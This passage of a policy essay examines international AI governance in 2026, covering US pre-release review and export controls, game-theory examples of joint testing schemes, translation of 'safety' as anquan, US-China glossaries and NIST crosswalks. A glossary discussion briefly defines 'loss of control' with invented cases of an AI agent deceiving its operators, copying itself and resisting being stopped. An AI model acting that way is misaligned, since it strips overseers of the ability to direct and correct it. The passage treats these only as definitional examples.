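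The order that followed on 2 June created a voluntary scheme. Critics of the draft had feared that voluntary review could harden into licensing in practice, Lawfare reported, and events soon gave them support:

- **12 June.** The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a federal ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July.
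- **26 June.** OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners and explained that the government had asked it to.
- **8 July.** Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Conner made a similar case in an article for the Center for American Progress, so the two articles represent one opinion. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* separately reaches a related conclusion, describing the action against Anthropic as arbitrary because it apparently followed Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) rather than formal tests or agreed thresholds.

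Just Security counters that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a new law from Congress or existing statutory authority, which the order does not invoke. Courts would quickly stop an attempt to do so. But a government can influence releases without a licensing law if companies fear that it will use other powers, such as export controls, against them. The June events are good evidence of such influence, but weaker evidence of a settled rule that every developer needs permission.

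The detailed framework is still secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

It is even unclear which American institution is responsible. A centre within the Commerce Department had agreements to test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The June order gave the lead on a new scheme to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, and Brookings could not tell whether that scheme would connect to the centre's work. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said that staff at the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,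 were reporting informally to a White House office. A British evaluator who wanted to compare methods would have trouble identifying the right American counterpart.

Other governments have responded by asking about supply. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that after the hold on Fable 5, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. For these countries, finding out whether they can buy the models next year takes priority over debating common testing rules.

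The EU also changed course in summer 2026, when it postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The Act's transparency rules still took effect in August, and the postponed obligations mainly concern particular uses of AI, such as recruitment, rather than frontier models. But a foreign legislature that had copied the Act a year earlier would have adopted a timetable the EU then abandoned.

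### An invented testing scheme

A simple example shows why the five causes need different remedies. Suppose states X and Y are considering a joint testing scheme that can work only if both take part. Each state gives up 2 by taking part, then gains 10 if the scheme works and nothing if it fails. Staying out is worth 0.

A state that puts the chance of success at *p* expects a net gain of 10*p* − 2, so it should join if *p* is above 0.2. X thinks the chance is 0.5 and expects to gain 3, so it joins. Y thinks the chance is 0.1 and expects to lose 1, so it refuses. The two states face the same possible gains and losses, and they decide differently only because their estimates differ.

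Suppose their experts then study the scheme together and settle on a chance of 0.3. Both states now expect to gain 1, so both join. If the experts had settled on 0.15, both would have expected to lose 0.5 and stayed out. Shared understanding would then have ended X's support without winning Y's, which might still be a good result if the scheme really was that weak.

Now suppose the scheme would also expose secrets worth 4 to Y. Y's expected gain falls to 10*p* − 6, so it needs *p* to be at least 0.6.

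| Situation | Estimates of success | X's expected gain | Y's expected gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | X 0.5, Y 0.1 | +3 | −1 | Y refuses |
| Shared estimate | 0.3 | +1 | +1 | Both join |
| Lower shared estimate | 0.15 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Both refuse |
| Shared estimate, with Y's secrets exposed | 0.3 | +1 | −3 | Y refuses |

In the last case, without compensation, more analysis of the chance of success helps only if it doubles the estimate from 0.3 to 0.6. X could offer to compensate Y, but at 0.3 X gains only 1 and Y loses 3, so no payment would leave both better off. Compensation can work only if the shared estimate is above 0.4, where their combined gain becomes positive.

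Negotiators could also redesign the scheme to expose fewer secrets. At a shared estimate of 0.3, Y would break even if the loss from exposed secrets fell from 4 to 1. Reducing exposure is a different research problem from estimating whether testing works, and engineers may be better placed to solve it than diplomats.

A serious accident could also change Y's answer. If it convinced both states that a working scheme was worth 20 instead of 10, Y would break even at 0.3 despite the exposed secrets. This matches Chatham House's prediction that substantial AI governance may emerge only when inaction is clearly more politically damaging than coordination. The incidents of 2026 seem to have been serious enough to produce a reporting channel but not an inspectorate.

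### An invented choice between standards

In other cases both states want a common mechanism but prefer different versions. Suppose X and Y need a common format for test results, but X's companies already use standard A and Y's use standard B. The table gives X's payoff first and Y's second.

| | Y chooses A | Y chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **X chooses A** | 5, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **X chooses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

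Both states do better with either common standard than with two separate ones. Once they share a standard, neither gains by switching alone, so each common standard is an equilibrium. Each is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome helps one state without hurting the other. Older textbooks call this game the "battle of the sexes". Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, notes that the name has fallen out of use and prefers "mixed-motive coordination game".

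Even with better information, X and Y may not settle on a standard, because they can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about what to do. They can also fail to coordinate. If they choose at the same moment and cannot predict each other, there is an equilibrium in which each picks its favourite with a probability of 5/8. They then match only about 47% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of about 1.9. Either state would do better by accepting the other's favourite and getting 3, but each would rather the other gave in.

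Power can determine which standard is adopted. Suppose X has such a large market that it would gain 4 by using standard A alone. X then does best with A whatever Y chooses, so Y accepts A without being threatened and gets 3 instead of 0. Farrell uses this kind of game to explain the political scientist Jack Knight's argument that power matters more to how social rules emerge than most economists think.

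Participants in the Brookings discussion thought that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents. Both countries have large enough markets to live with a split for some time. A smaller country that buys agents from both would have to support two systems, and it has little influence over which one prevails.

### When knowledge changes outcomes and when power does

Political scientists argued about this distinction long before advanced AI. In the 1991 article *Global Communications and National Power*, Stephen Krasner examined international rules for broadcasting, radio frequencies, telecommunications and satellite observation of the Earth. He argued that states were mostly choosing among points on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which one state can gain only if another loses, rather than failing to notice a better arrangement. In his account, relative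 power did most to determine which point they chose.

The level of conflict among states varied by issue. Before the 1970s, allocating radio frequencies caused little conflict because states mainly wanted to avoid interfering with each other. New technologies then changed what states wanted and what they could do, and disputes over frequencies grew. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing, states disagreed about basic principles and power was very unequal. No international regime developed, and stronger states did as they pleased.

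A year later, Peter Haas gave knowledge a larger role in his 1992 *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas studied epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Their influence comes from uncertainty, because a government that does not understand a technical problem may not know its own interests and so turns to experts to explain the likely consequences of each action. If similar experts advise several governments and gain positions in their ministries, policies can converge.

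The case in Adler (1992) is the most relevant to AI because it involves rivals with secrets. The US government based its negotiations with the Soviet Union on the ideas of American arms-control experts, and the regime that limited defences against ballistic missiles grew out of those ideas. Adler describes the experts as several factions with some common ground, which suggests that AI researchers would not need complete agreement to have an effect.

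Haas also recognised the limits of expert influence. A study of postwar economic planning in the same issue found that experts could agree only in areas that were not politically contested. When evidence is ambiguous and experts are divided, political considerations tend to determine the outcome. Earlier research on American science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and temporary at best. The evidence has not become much broader since. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most later work focused narrowly on groups of scientists.

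In the invented examples, Haas's argument applies when X and Y have compatible interests but don't know whether the testing scheme will work, while Krasner's applies when they know what each standard would do and want different ones. For AI, Krasner's account predicts trouble for any global regulator, since power is concentrated in two countries and governments disagree on the basic principle of who should make the rules. Incident reporting has better prospects on his account because both countries want to avoid the same outcome.

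Real negotiations usually contain both problems. Sebenius (1992), in *Challenging conventional explanations of international cooperation*, criticises scholars who treat power and knowledge as rival explanations, because the two interact in bargaining. He accepts Krasner's evidence of conflict over who gets what, but considers it a very strong claim that states had already reached the Pareto frontier, since this would require proof that no other arrangement was better for everyone. In the example of the two standards, X and Y might find a third format that gives each 4.5, or use A for test results and B for incident reports. Finding such options takes knowledge even when the dispute is about interests.

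Sebenius also treats experts as participants in the bargaining. In his account, an epistemic community is a coalition of "believers" that wants to grow until it can secure its preferred policy. A government could therefore reasonably ask whether the experts who produce a shared estimate also favour a particular mechanism.

### Whether "misunderstanding" disguises a conflict of interest

A sceptic could say that governments already understand each other and disagree because their interests conflict. On this view, the United States opposes global rules because it leads in AI, China opposes inspection because it has secrets to protect, and smaller states want access to the technology. The sceptic would add that calling these disputes misunderstandings flatters diplomats and researchers, because it implies that their workshops could resolve them.

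The objection is wrong about the simplest version of the testing scheme, where X and Y have identical interests and Y refuses only because it expects failure. But it is right once the scheme exposes Y's secrets, and also about the choice of standard, where the states still disagree after they understand everything.

These cases are hard to tell apart from outside, because a government that wants to protect secrets can say that it doubts the mechanism will work. Sebenius makes a point about bargaining that suggests a partial test. Parties with different forecasts can both gain from an agreement whose terms depend on what happens. Suppose X offers to pay Y 2 if the testing scheme fails. If Y sincerely puts the chance of success at 0.1 and has no secrets at stake, the offer turns its expected loss of 1 into an expected gain of 0.8. X, which puts the chance at 0.5, still expects to gain 2, so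 the two can cooperate without agreeing on the estimate.

If Y privately accepts the estimate of 0.3 but would lose secrets worth 4, the same offer leaves it with an expected loss of 1.6, and it refuses. A refusal would suggest that doubts about effectiveness were not the real obstacle. The test is imperfect, since a state that already wanted to join could pretend to have doubts to collect the payment. Both sides would also have to agree in advance on what counts as failure, which is also a problem of shared understanding. A simpler test, without offering a payment, is to ask a reluctant government what evidence would change its mind.

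By this standard, the sceptic has a strong case about a binding treaty between the United States and China. The American objection to global governance is about who holds authority, and the Chinese objection, in Chatham House's account, is about exposure. Neither depends much on an estimate of whether inspections would work. The case is weaker for outside testing and incident reporting, where there is little evidence, many governments cannot yet judge the proposals, and even the American scheme is hard to describe. Governments may well discover conflicts of interest there too, but most do not yet know enough about the mechanisms to be sure what their interests are.

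## How the same terms come to mean different things in different countries

Officials have to understand the words that describe a mechanism before they can judge whether it serves their country. They can misunderstand a word because their language has no exact equivalent, because another government attaches different rules to it, or because people use it as a slogan without defining it.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

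The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) translates both "safety" and "security", which English-speaking engineers usually keep apart. Safety concerns harm a system might do to its surroundings, as when a self-driving car misreads a junction, while security concerns harm attackers might do to the system, as when a hacker takes over the car. In *Not All anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) notes that the two interact, since a hacker can cause a crash, but argues that engineers need to separate them before they can study how one leads to the other.

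Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to signal a focus on national security and crime. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so Chinese readers would miss the change if a translator used it in both names.

Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use 安保 (*anbao*) for security. Diplomats already use *anbao* for protective measures, as in the name of a Chinese-Peruvian arrangement that protects Chinese staff and companies in Peru. Zhao rejects another candidate, *anfang*, because Chinese readers associate it with burglar alarms and video surveillance, which have little to do with encryption or protecting model weights.

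The main reason for the proposal is that a vague word can hide a gap in an argument. Suppose a carmaker tells reviewers it has a safeguard against every hazard it has identified. An attacker could still get past the checks on software updates and change how the car perceives obstacles. If the review papers describe everything as an "*anquan* problem", the reviewers might check the list of hazards and never ask for an analysis of possible attackers.

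Zhao considers established usage the strongest objection to the new term *anbao*, since China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law both have *anquan* in their titles. Zhao proposes leaving official names alone and adding *anbao* in papers, textbooks and glossaries. Zhao also answers the complaint that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term by pointing out that "firewall" and "sandbox" came from outside computing too.

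This is one researcher's proposal and the car example is hypothetical, so it is unclear how often the shared word misleads reviewers. Zhao accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference, but they have to explain it each time.

Countries can disagree about whether AI safety includes controlling political speech, and new terms would not settle that. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed commitments on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw a surprising consensus on safeguards between leading Chinese and American developers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes this. Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to national standards that list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" first, and require at least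 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. When the project's researchers asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, two recommended none.

The newsletter AI Safety in China is probably describing the same standards, but it calls them "AI security" standards and says that they focus on current harms rather than frontier risks. Someone who read both accounts in English could easily conclude that China had issued two sets of standards.

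China Media Project gives good evidence of what Chinese regulators enforce first, but weaker evidence of what the companies meant by their pledge, because *anquan* can cover both censorship and catastrophic accidents, and a Chinese government framework also warns about AI escaping human control. Zhao's terms would not separate the two, because *anbao* would distinguish attacks from accidents but not physical dangers from political ones. If a chatbot produced a banned slogan without any attacker's help, a regulator could still call it an *anquan* failure because, in the regulator's view, the system would be harming society.

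### One word in different systems of rules

Even when a word is translated perfectly, it can lead to different official procedures in different countries. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) looks for such differences in official texts from the EU, the United States and China published between 2023 and 2025. It names three of the texts: the EU AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

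Their software moved a window of 15 words through the texts, one word at a time, and recorded which terms appeared in it together. It treated phrases such as "high risk" as single words. The researchers then scored each pair of terms with a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as chance would predict and 1 if they only ever appear together. The researchers also mapped the terms as a network and measured how many links each term had and how well connected its neighbours were.

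| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms closest to "safety" or *anquan* | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |
| Term with most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* |
| Terms with the best-connected neighbours | Conformity assessment, notified body (an organisation that certifies products) | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |

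Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to optimise, and China as infrastructure to keep stable. They call this "structural incommensurability", meaning that governments use the same words for different things, so technical adjustments alone cannot align their rules.

The European result is based on plenty of text, since "health" appears 83 times. The American result is much weaker because the texts seem to mention "robustness" and "reliability" only about once each. Each word appears in exactly 15 windows, and a single mention normally falls within 15 successive windows.

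A single mention of a word can produce a high score. The published figures imply about 2,000 windows in the American texts, of which 280 contain "safety". By chance, "safety" would appear in about 2 of the 15 windows that contain "robustness", but it appears in 14, or 6.7 times as many as expected. Dividing log₂ 6.7 by log₂(2,000/14) gives 0.38, the figure in the table. One sentence listing the qualities of a good AI system could account for this result. The Chinese link with "stability" is based on about nine mentions.

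Translation also complicates the comparison with China. *Anquan* includes national security, so it would naturally appear near words about social order more often than the English "safety" does. A fairer test would count "safety" and "security" together in the English texts. The researchers caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do in practice. Biden's order is also no longer in force.

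The study therefore supports a link between safety and product certification in the EU, offers some evidence of a link with social stability in China, and provides little reliable evidence about the United States. The term "incommensurability" also seems too strong, because a European official can learn that a Chinese safety filing covers political content, and the study recommends better ways of translating between the systems.

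### "Trustworthy" and "human-centric" AI

Some terms are so agreeable that nobody objects to them. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* examined 13 documents from 2018 to 2025, eight from EU bodies and one each from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher labelled the ideas in six of the documents by hand and found 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six. The team also ran all 13 documents through BERTopic, software that groups sentences on similar subjects. After two team members named the groups, there were 100 topics in the EU documents and 58 in the others, with 26 in common.

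The documents agree that trustworthy AI is achievable and that many groups should help govern it, but they differ on how far companies should regulate themselves. The EU's texts also shifted over time from ethical principles towards compliance and enforcement, while accountability became less prominent. The researchers conclude that words such as "trustworthy" and "human-centric" often stand for different values.

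They offer that conclusion in their policy recommendations and do not compare how each document defines the words. The topic software can show that two documents discuss trust, but not that they mean different things by it. The conclusion is therefore best read as the judgement of people who know a set of mostly EU documents well.

EU, American and Chinese documents define trustworthy AI differently. The EU's 2019 guidelines define it as lawful, ethical and robust. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled, bases trust on alignment with society's core values and on limiting harm to individuals, groups and societies. It notes that a testable definition "remains a work in progress". *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, calls for a "people-centered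 approach" that keeps AI under human control, and it limits transparency where openness would harm national interests.

The Chinese entry also makes "ensuring social security" a condition of developing AI. The phrase almost certainly translates *shehui anquan*, the safety or security of society, though an English reader might think of pensions. Under that condition, a chatbot that refused to discuss a banned political subject might count as trustworthy. A European lawyer could object that the chatbot restricted freedom of expression, even if both countries' governments had signed a pledge to build "trustworthy, human-centric AI".

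Governments may also choose words that suit them. Dong (2025), in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?*, argues that the American emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" makes large American companies look like essential partners in controlling the danger. Dong also argues that European talk of ethics and trustworthy AI extends the EU's experience of regulating data, and that China presents AI safety as a global public good. Dong writes as a participant, having belonged to the working group that wrote the Chinese glossary. The argument is still a useful warning that better definitions will not end a dispute over which risks deserve attention.

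### How the OECD defined an AI system

Governments have had more success defining "AI system". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, included a definition in the AI principles its members adopted in May 2019. The members revised the definition in November 2023, and the OECD published its reasons for each change.

| Subject | 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason for the change |
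|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | "Human-defined" | "Explicit or implicit" | Some systems acquire goals that nobody programmed directly |
| Input | No mention | The system "infers, from the input it receives" | Systems work from data and rules, which people or machines may supply |
| Output | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | To make clear that generative AI is included |
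| Surroundings | "Real or virtual" | "Physical or virtual" | Virtual environments are real too |
| Change over time | Levels of autonomy | The same, plus "adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use |

One aim was to align the definition with rules that the EU and Japan were preparing. In late 2023, Karathanasis, writing on AI-Regulation.com, compared the new text with the European Parliament's draft for the AI Act. The two differed only in the words "infer", "input", "content" and "adaptiveness". The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, includes all four ideas in Article 3.

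Two American laws draw on different versions of the OECD's definition of an AI system. The federal National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 follows the 2019 wording, including "human-defined objectives". California's 2025 statute on frontier models follows the newer wording, but uses it to define an "artificial intelligence model" instead of a system. A lawyer could argue that an AI pursuing goals it picked up in training falls under the Californian definition but not the federal one.

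The OECD definition of an AI system probably spread because governments could accept it without taking on any obligations. The OECD (2024) explains that its purpose is to show what counts as an AI system under the organisation's own recommendation. The OECD also had a committee that could revise the text when generative AI made it look dated.

The OECD's definition of AI covers film recommenders as well as the most capable models, so a law on frontier AI needs a further test, such as a compute threshold. China is not an OECD member, and the Tsinghua CISS glossary uses a 2018 Chinese definition that counts theories and methods as AI, along with technologies and systems. A treaty restricting exports of "AI" could therefore cover a research paper under the Chinese definition but not under the OECD's.

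### Merged lists and parallel lists

The EU and the United States tried to agree on a shared vocabulary through their Trade and Technology Council, a forum for officials from both sides. In May 2023 they published a list of 65 AI terms, with European and American interpretations as well as shared definitions, and they issued a second edition in April 2024. The list gave officials a common reference for discussing risk, but it didn't change the law on either side, so a European regulator still had to apply the AI Act's own definitions.

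American and Chinese experts instead kept separate glossaries. Since 2019, Brookings and Tsinghua have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Participants found early on that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other, according to Brookings (2025). According to Tsinghua CISS, the two sides discussed which terms to include at the first meeting of a terminology working group and agreed to explain their own entries. Each side published its first glossary in 2024.

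The work has been slow. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two teams exchanged 20 AI risk terms and then defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). By June 2026 the dialogue had gone through 14 rounds (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). Neither glossary is official, so a government could reject any entry.

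Parallel entries have the advantage of leaving differences visible. The American glossary defines "loss of control" as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, including because the system deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), includes this but also lists cases in which extremists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Applying the two entries to invented cases shows where they part:

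| Invented case | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent deceives its operators and resists their attempts to stop it | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| A faulty agent damages a factory, and its operators then switch it off | Probably not | Loss of control |
| An obedient chatbot helps a terrorist design a chemical weapon | Not loss of control | Loss of control |

The Chinese researchers found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI, so they also suggested borrowing from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it supports the group and helps to plan its military actions. A stricter standard, "effective control", requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If lawyers applied the stricter standard to AI, an agent that chose its own steps towards a goal could be outside human control even while working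 as intended. The choice of standard would therefore greatly affect any rule requiring companies to keep AI under control.

People who share a language can also understand the same term differently. The American glossary defines existential risk as the risk of an event that permanently harms at least 20% of the world's population, or makes at least half of global infrastructure or habitable land unusable, even temporarily. A worldwide power failure could qualify under this definition, but many people who sign statements about existential risk have human extinction in mind.

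### What a formal vocabulary records

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* recommends using the Simple Knowledge Organization System (SKOS), a World Wide Web Consortium standard, to build a formal vocabulary. Unlike most glossaries, a formal vocabulary records how concepts relate to each other as well as what they mean, in a form that software can read.

Each SKOS entry describes a concept and can give it a preferred label in every language. It can also define the concept and list broader, narrower and related ones. It can link the concept to its nearest counterpart in another vocabulary and record how close the match is.

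The entry for "safety" shows why this is useful. The table, based mainly on definitions in Zhao's glossary, compares the English word with *anquan* as people use it now and as Zhao would like them to use it.

| Field | English | Chinese, current use | Chinese, Zhao's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred label | Safety | 安全 (*anquan*) | 安全 (*anquan*) |
| Definition | Freedom from intolerable risk, especially of harm to people, property or the environment | The same, plus protection against attack and misuse | The same as the English |
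| Broader term | Dependability | No single term, because *anquan* also covers national security | Dependability |
| Narrower terms | Functional safety (protection against equipment failures) | Functional safety, cybersecurity, data security | Functional safety |
| Related term | Security | None, because *anquan* includes security | 安保 (*anbao*), security |
| Match with English "safety" | Not applicable | Broader | Close |

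The last row records *anquan* as broader than either "safety" or "security". If one editor instead recorded it as an exact match for "safety" and another recorded it as an exact match for "security", software that follows exact matches from one vocabulary to the next would conclude that the two English words mean the same thing. SKOS also offers a "close" match for terms that are similar enough for some purposes, and software is not supposed to chain these together.

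A government could use such a vocabulary to find foreign laws that its searches would otherwise miss. An official looking for Chinese rules on AI security would find documents with *anquan* in the title, along with a warning that some deal with accidents or political content.

The vocabulary's editors would still have to decide which definition comes first and whose label is preferred, and governments could dispute both choices. A company also could not learn its duties from an entry for "safety", because those are in each country's rules. The vocabulary would mainly help people find the passages they need to compare.

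### When vague terms help

Diplomats might object that this much precision would have prevented many agreements. The 28 countries at Bletchley could sign a declaration about "frontier" models partly because signing didn't commit them to a threshold. If the hosts had insisted on defining "control" first, some delegations might have left. Vague wording keeps governments talking, and it can stay usable longer than a precise definition. The OECD, for example, had to drop "human-defined" from its definition of an AI system after four years.

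Countries can also agree on a precise definition that commits them to very little. The Chinese glossary cites a government paper that defines an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon by five features, including full autonomy and no means of stopping it after activation. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so a ban using that definition might prohibit almost nothing. The American glossary, by contrast, counts a weapon as autonomous even if a human supervisor can override it.

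A well-known example from outside AI of the trouble vague wording can cause is UN Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously in November 1967. It called for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied" in that year's war. The English text doesn't say "the territories", but the French "des territoires" can mean "from the territories". The ambiguity helped the Council agree, but governments have argued ever since about whether the resolution requires withdrawal from all of the land or only some of it.

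Vague terms do the most harm when someone has to act on them and has no time to ask what they mean. An incident channel can require officials to act within hours, while the phrase "frontier AI" in a declaration does not. Suppose the United States and China agreed to warn each other about any "loss of control", and an American company found that a terrorist had used its chatbot to design a chemical weapon. An American official following the Brookings entry would see no reason to call Beijing. Chinese officials who later learned of the case could conclude that Washington had hidden it.

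It also matters whether anyone can settle the meaning later. The OECD's members approved a short definition in November 2023, and the organisation published a longer explanation the following March. The UN's undefined phrase "common understandings" does little harm while governments are only consulting each other, but by the 2027 meeting the co-chairs will have to know whether it requires a text that every government accepts or only a fair summary of their views.

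Negotiators can easily test whether a vague term is dangerous by asking each side to apply it to a few invented cases, like those in the table on loss of control. If the answers match, they may not need a definition. If the answers differ but no duty depends on the term, they can leave it vague. If a duty does depend on it, they could list the events it covers instead of writing a general definition. For example, governments can agree that they should report an AI agent breaking into a state database without agreeing on what "control" means.

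## How countries' rules are compared line by line

Once officials know what each other's terms mean, they can compare the rules themselves. They usually do this with a crosswalk, a table that matches each requirement of one rulebook with its nearest counterpart in another. Companies can use a good crosswalk to see which foreign duties they already meet, and governments can use it to see what their own laws leave out. Very different rulebooks can look alike, however, if the crosswalk is done poorly.

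### How to make a crosswalk

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) method for matching cybersecurity and privacy documents also suits AI rules. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) advises experts to begin by writing down who will use the comparison table and why. A company trying to avoid repeating a test needs a different table than a diplomat looking for gaps in the law does.

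The experts then split each rulebook into single requirements. A rule that developers must "test their models and report serious failures within 15 days" contains at least three: to test, to report, and to meet the deadline. More detail is usually more useful but takes more time. A document with 10 broad ideas might contain 1,000 narrow ones, and matching all of them may not be worth the effort.

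Next, they pair each requirement with its nearest counterpart and grade the match. NIST uses five grades from set theory, the mathematics of collections. The examples here are invented.

| Grade | Rule A covers | Rule B covers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Deaths | Deaths |
| A is a subset of B | Deaths | Deaths and serious injuries |
| A is a superset of B | Deaths and serious injuries | Deaths |
| A intersects with B | Deaths and power cuts | Deaths and stolen model weights |
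| No relationship | Deaths | Labels on AI-generated images |

The grade depends on whether the experts are comparing the wording, the meaning or the practical result. Two NIST documents contain nearly the same sentence about managing identities, but one mentions "users" and the other "individuals". Experts comparing the wording would grade the sentences as only intersecting, but those comparing the meaning would grade them as equal if both words refer to the same people.

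Requirements with no counterpart stay in the table as gaps, and the experts give a reason for every grade. They should also have other specialists review a sample early, since one person's reading can bias the whole table. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving the owners of both documents where possible. Matching often exposes ambiguous wording, which the owners can fix in the next edition.

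Many published crosswalks skip the grading and record only that two items are related. These tables save a little time, according to Scarfone and colleagues, but readers still have to study both documents to learn how the items are related.

Grades matter even more when experts compare many rulebooks. Comparing every pair of 20 rulebooks takes 190 tables, while matching the other 19 to one central rulebook takes 19. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for companies, already serves as such a centre. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists tables that link it to documents from Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

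The shortcut works only for some grades. If A is a subset of B and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C, but intersections do not carry over. Suppose A covers deaths and power cuts, B covers deaths and stolen weights, and C covers stolen weights and banned content. A overlaps with B, and B with C, but A and C have nothing in common. Someone who joined two ungraded tables through the American framework could therefore report a match between Singapore and Japan that does not exist.

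### Splitting "transparency" into requirements

At the UN Dialogue in July 2026, Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology services company, described a failed attempt to automate this work. Infosys had tried to build an AI model that would match up the rules of the many countries where it operates. The model had trouble with words such as "transparency", according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Ahmed said that transparency in ISO's texts means that a model must be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it means that a company must supply evidence such as system logs. The intention is similar, but a company could keep perfect logs of a model whose decisions nobody can explain.

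Ahmed's example simplifies both sides. ISO's AI vocabulary defines explainability separately from transparency, and the AI Act uses "transparency" for several duties. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to give their customers enough information to interpret the output, including how to collect and read the logs, while a different article requires the logging itself. Article 50 requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot.

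These complications strengthen Ahmed's argument for going "2, 3 steps down" and matching specific controls. "Transparency" covers at least four requirements: explaining an output, keeping logs, giving customers instructions and disclosing that a system is AI. A crosswalk can grade each one separately, whereas a single row for "transparency" would hide the differences.

### The United States with Singapore and Japan

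In October 2023 the United States and Singapore published a crosswalk between NIST's framework and AI Verify, Singapore's voluntary testing framework. It was the first that either government had completed with another, according to *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI). The Singaporean regulator IMDA announced that the two frameworks "are aligned".

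The table gives limited support for that description. NIST (2023) matched a single American category, on policies and procedures for managing risk, with items under nine Singaporean headings, from fairness to security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore's AI Verify Testing Framework* attributes these loose matches to the documents' different purposes, since NIST's helps an organisation manage risk and Singapore's helps it test a system. AI Verify also includes software that tests a model's fairness and robustness. The two agencies left those tests out because NIST's framework has no testing toolkit to match them with.

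A second crosswalk, for generative AI, followed in May 2025. It lists 212 actions that NIST suggests and pairs each with at least one item in AI Verify (NIST, 2025). The table has no grades and no column for gaps, so it does not show how closely the paired items agree. One Singaporean item, Accountability 9.10.1, appears beside 19 different American actions. It can hardly be equivalent to all of them, and a company that had completed that item would not know which of the 19 actions it still had to take.

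The American and Japanese agencies went further by describing the differences in words. They compared terms first and published a table of concepts in September 2024. NIST's *Crosswalk 2* covers 39 topics and reports "No differences noted" for 33 of them. According to a footnote, this means there are no major conceptual differences, though there may be minor ones.

The six remaining topics are more informative. For example, both documents warn about adversarial attacks, but only the American one emphasises adversarial testing. NIST's document mainly covers how to shut an AI system down safely when it is retired, while Japan's covers what to tell the people affected. The table matches three American items on AI incidents with 26 Japanese passages and notes no differences, so a reader would have to go through all 29 to find out whether the two countries expect the same report.

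### The Hiroshima code and the ASEAN guide

Japan is also working with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) to compare the Hiroshima code of conduct with ASEAN's guide to AI governance. The code, which the G7 agreed in October 2023, asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 voluntary actions, such as assessing risks before release, securing model weights and sharing information about incidents. ASEAN has expanded its guide to cover generative AI. Japan and Singapore lead the comparison, according to the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026), a voluntary network of 66 countries and regions that support the code.

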